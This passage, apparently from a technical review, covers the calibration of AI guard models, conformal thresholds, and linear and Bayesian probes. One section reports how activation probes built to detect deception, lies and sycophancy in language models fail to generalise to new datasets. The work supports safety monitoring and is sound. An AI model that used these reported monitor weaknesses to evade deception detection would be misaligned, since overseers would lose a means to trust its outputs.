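| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.781 | 0.371 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.785 | 0.348 |
| Single network, focal loss | 0.801 | 0.302 |

The ensemble ranked comments slightly better but was slightly worse at detecting its own errors, while dropout was slightly better at both. Focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight in training, improved the ranking more than either averaging method, but it made the uncertainty less useful.

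Averaging could matter more if texts differed greatly in variance. In the threshold example, the MAP fit would send the familiar text to a moderator first, because 0.95 is closer to one half than 0.98, while averaging would send the unfamiliar text first. The small differences in the table suggest that such reversals were rare for these BERT classifiers or did not help much. Real moderators also make mistakes, most likely on the same ambiguous comments that are difficult for the classifier, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit of review.

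A single fitted model can have a much lower error rate on the cases it decides if it refers uncertain ones for further review. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model referred the half of its cases in which it was least confident. Its error rate was 5.5% on the cases it kept and 17.2% on all cases, which implies about 29% on those it referred. Few services could have people review half their traffic, so the referred cases would usually have to go to a slower model.

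### Calibrating guard models

Review rules with fixed cut-offs depend on calibration. Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guard models on public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Llama-Guard, an early and widely used model, had errors of 28.5% for prompts and 22.7% for responses. Several of the models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

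The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by a single number T. MacKay's formula also divides the log-odds, but by a number that grows with their variance. In the threshold example, it divides by 1.09 for the familiar text and by 2.98 for the unfamiliar one. If the validation set contains only familiar texts, T will be about 1.09, and the unfamiliar text will get a probability of 0.97. Temperature scaling can therefore match averaging on familiar text with almost no extra computation, but it cannot apply a larger divisor to unfamiliar text.

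Liu and colleagues' results illustrate how the validation set limits temperature scaling. They chose each guard model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and applied it to the other benchmarks. For Llama-Guard, this lowered the ECE from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 29.8% to 29.1% on average across the other six prompt benchmarks. Temperature scaling helped more with responses, where it lowered the average ECE for eight of the nine models, usually by 1 to 3 points, but raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model.

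They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no validation labels. The developer gives the guard model an empty prompt, then divides the probability of each answer to a real prompt by the probability of the same answer to the empty one. This shifts the log-odds by a constant instead of rescaling them. Llama-Guard2 gave an empty prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the correction adds 4.5 to the log-odds of harm for every prompt. Its average ECE on prompts fell from 22.9% to 20.0%, but WildGuard's rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. An empty prompt is safe, so a model that gives it a high probability of safety is not necessarily biased.

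Newer guard models still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers on its benchmarks but have less reliable confidence estimates. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 8.75%. It scores how well a text fits each label instead of predicting the label directly. The improvement therefore came from changing the likelihood, without averaging over parameters.

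A developer without access to a guard model's internals can train a second model to estimate whether the guard's decisions are correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this approach on 13 datasets held out from training. Even the best pairing of guard and confidence model had an average expected calibration error of 20.6%, so a separate confidence model is vulnerable to the same distribution shifts as the guard.

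### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction controls the false alarm rate without calibrated probabilities. For a target rate α, the developer scores n held-out harmless texts, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The system flags a new text if its score is above the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. If a new harmless text comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The system flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1% (or less if scores are tied). The proof uses no properties of the classifier, so the 1% limit holds for a badly overfitted model as well as for an exact posterior average. Because the limit covers only harmless texts, it does not depend on how common harm is,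 but it also does not guarantee how many harmful texts the system catches.

Conformal prediction and averaging can be combined. Averaging changes how the texts are ranked, and a conformal threshold then sets the false-alarm rate for that ranking. Comparing a MAP fit with an averaged prediction at the same conformal false-alarm rate would also prevent a badly chosen threshold from favouring either one.

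The assumption of a common source fails under covariate shift. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applied the method to email, with α = 0.01. A BERT classifier whose threshold was set on legitimate emails from the Enron collection flagged 17 of 801 legitimate emails (2.1%) from another collection, SpamAssassin. The expected number was 8, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With Claude as the scorer, the rate was 0.6%. A conformal threshold can therefore still keep the false-positive rate below α when the source changes, but this is no longer guaranteed.

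Guarantees for systems that answer only when confident have the same limitation. *Available Guardrails* (2026) certified the precision of such a system on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, then raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30%. Precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data by the exact new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Changes in the rule that links requests to labels were harder to handle. After a mild change, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 91.3% by roughly halving the share of requests answered. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system stopped answering.

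### How penalised probes generalise

Linear probes most closely match the models in the earlier theory, because their features are fixed. They also have thousands of features and are trained on few labels, so one would expect the prior to matter a great deal.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a dataset that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes were tested first on types of XSTest prompt left out of training, then on OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. The last column uses a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

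| Probe on | XSTest, area under the curve | OR-Bench, area under the curve | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged at 0.5 | OR-Bench toxic prompts caught at the XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 34% |

The best text-only classifier scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. Part of the probes' advantage was therefore specific to XSTest. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so their false alarms come mainly from prompts that resemble harmful ones. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation and may contain errors.

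The last column matters most for choosing a threshold. Toxic prompts in OR-Bench received lower scores than unsafe prompts in XSTest, so a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught at most about a third of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Temperature scaling would not help, because dividing the scores and the threshold by the same number leaves every decision unchanged. To choose a threshold for a new source, the developer needs labelled prompts from that source.

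Averaging probably would not prevent the false alarms. XSTest prompts contain many alarming words, so a harmless one may closely resemble the text the probe was trained on. The variance of its log-odds would then be small, and averaging would leave it flagged.

Changing the language model harmed the probes' performance less than changing the dataset did. Tsatsos applied the same probes to chat and reasoning models trained from the four base models. The area under the curve on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Thresholds were again less stable. On the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in OR-Bench.

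Probes for deception show a similar pattern. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes perfectly separated honest from deceptive examples on data like those in training, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722. In one of these datasets, as in training, the instructions determined whether an answer was deceptive, and all but one probe scored above 0.95. In the other, deception depended on the content of the answer, and the best score was 0.706.

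The choice of features mattered a great deal. On the combined data, logistic regression scored 0.722 with activations averaged over the text and 0.571 with the last token's activations. More flexible probes improve scores less. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared logistic regression with several structured alternatives for detecting lies and found that the alternatives gave small or inconsistent gains. On one of its datasets, logistic regression scored as low as 0.40, so it ranked truthful statements above lies more often than not.

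Activation probes also struggle with shifts that occur in production, including very long inputs and multi-turn conversations, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

Outside information seems to help probes, as it did with other models. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) prompted a language model to adopt harmful and harmless personas and found the main directions in which its activations differed. They trained probes for deception and sycophancy using only those directions. Across ten datasets, these probes generalised better than probes trained on the full activations. Restricting the weights to a few directions is equivalent to using a prior with zero variance in all other directions, so the method uses an informed prior but no averaging.

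Some restrictions add no information beyond what a penalty already provides. *Grounding Probes* (2026) restricted a probe for detecting hallucinations to the directions in which activations vary most. Tuning the penalty on the full activations worked marginally better, probably because a ridge penalty already shrinks weights most in directions where the training activations hardly vary. It therefore has a similar effect to the restriction, without removing any direction entirely.

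### Bayesian probes

A probe's default penalty can be a poor prior for averaging. Tsatsos used the default penalty strength in scikit-learn, a common software library, which corresponds to a standard normal prior on each weight. With 4,096 standardised activations, this prior gives the log-odds of a typical text a standard deviation of 64. The prior therefore implies a probability above 0.99 or below 0.01 for about 94% of texts before any labels are used.

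This may not harm the MAP fit, but averaging over the posterior includes the full prior variance in directions that the labels don't constrain. The 450 prompts in XSTest can constrain at most 450 of the 4,096 directions. If a new text's activations were spread evenly over all 4,096, the log-odds variance would be about 3,600, and a MAP probability of 0.98 would become 0.53. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect should be smaller. Still, a developer who added a Laplace approximation to a standard probe without changing the penalty might find that almost no text reached a threshold of 0.9.

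*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by defining the prior in terms of probabilities. For any input, the probability of a positive label starts with a Beta(ε, ε) distribution. A positive label changes the distribution at that input to Beta(ε + s, ε) and a negative label to Beta(ε, ε + s), where s is the weight of one observation. A Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions, extends this evidence to inputs whose activations point in similar directions.

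For computation, the method approximates the Beta distribution by a Gaussian on the log-odds with variance 2 log(1 + 1/ε). This gives the log-odds a prior standard deviation of 1.2 for ε = 1 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1, compared with 64 under the default penalty. Because the method rescales the activations, this standard deviation is the same for every input and any number of activations. The model remains linear in the rescaled activations, and its approximate posterior has an exact formula, so prediction needs no sampling.

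The posterior also distinguishes two reasons for a probability near one half. If two nearly identical texts have opposite labels, a third text like them gets a probability near one half because the label is unclear. A text unlike anything in training also gets about one half, but the posterior distribution of that probability is much wider. The rule based on p(1 − p) treats both cases alike, but the distinction would be useful in moderation. A reviewer can settle the unfamiliar case, and the new label will improve the probe, whereas reviewers may disagree about the unclear case.

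Wang and colleagues tested the method on images, where it learned concepts from very few examples and detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as established methods. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) applies Bayesian linear regression to a language model's activations, but to judge whether factual answers are correct. No published study appears to compare a Bayesian and a penalised probe on the same safety data. A fair comparison would give both probes the same activations and tune them on the same labels. It would then set both to the same false-alarm rate on harmless text and count the harmful texts each catches in a new dataset, with and without a fixed limit on reviews.
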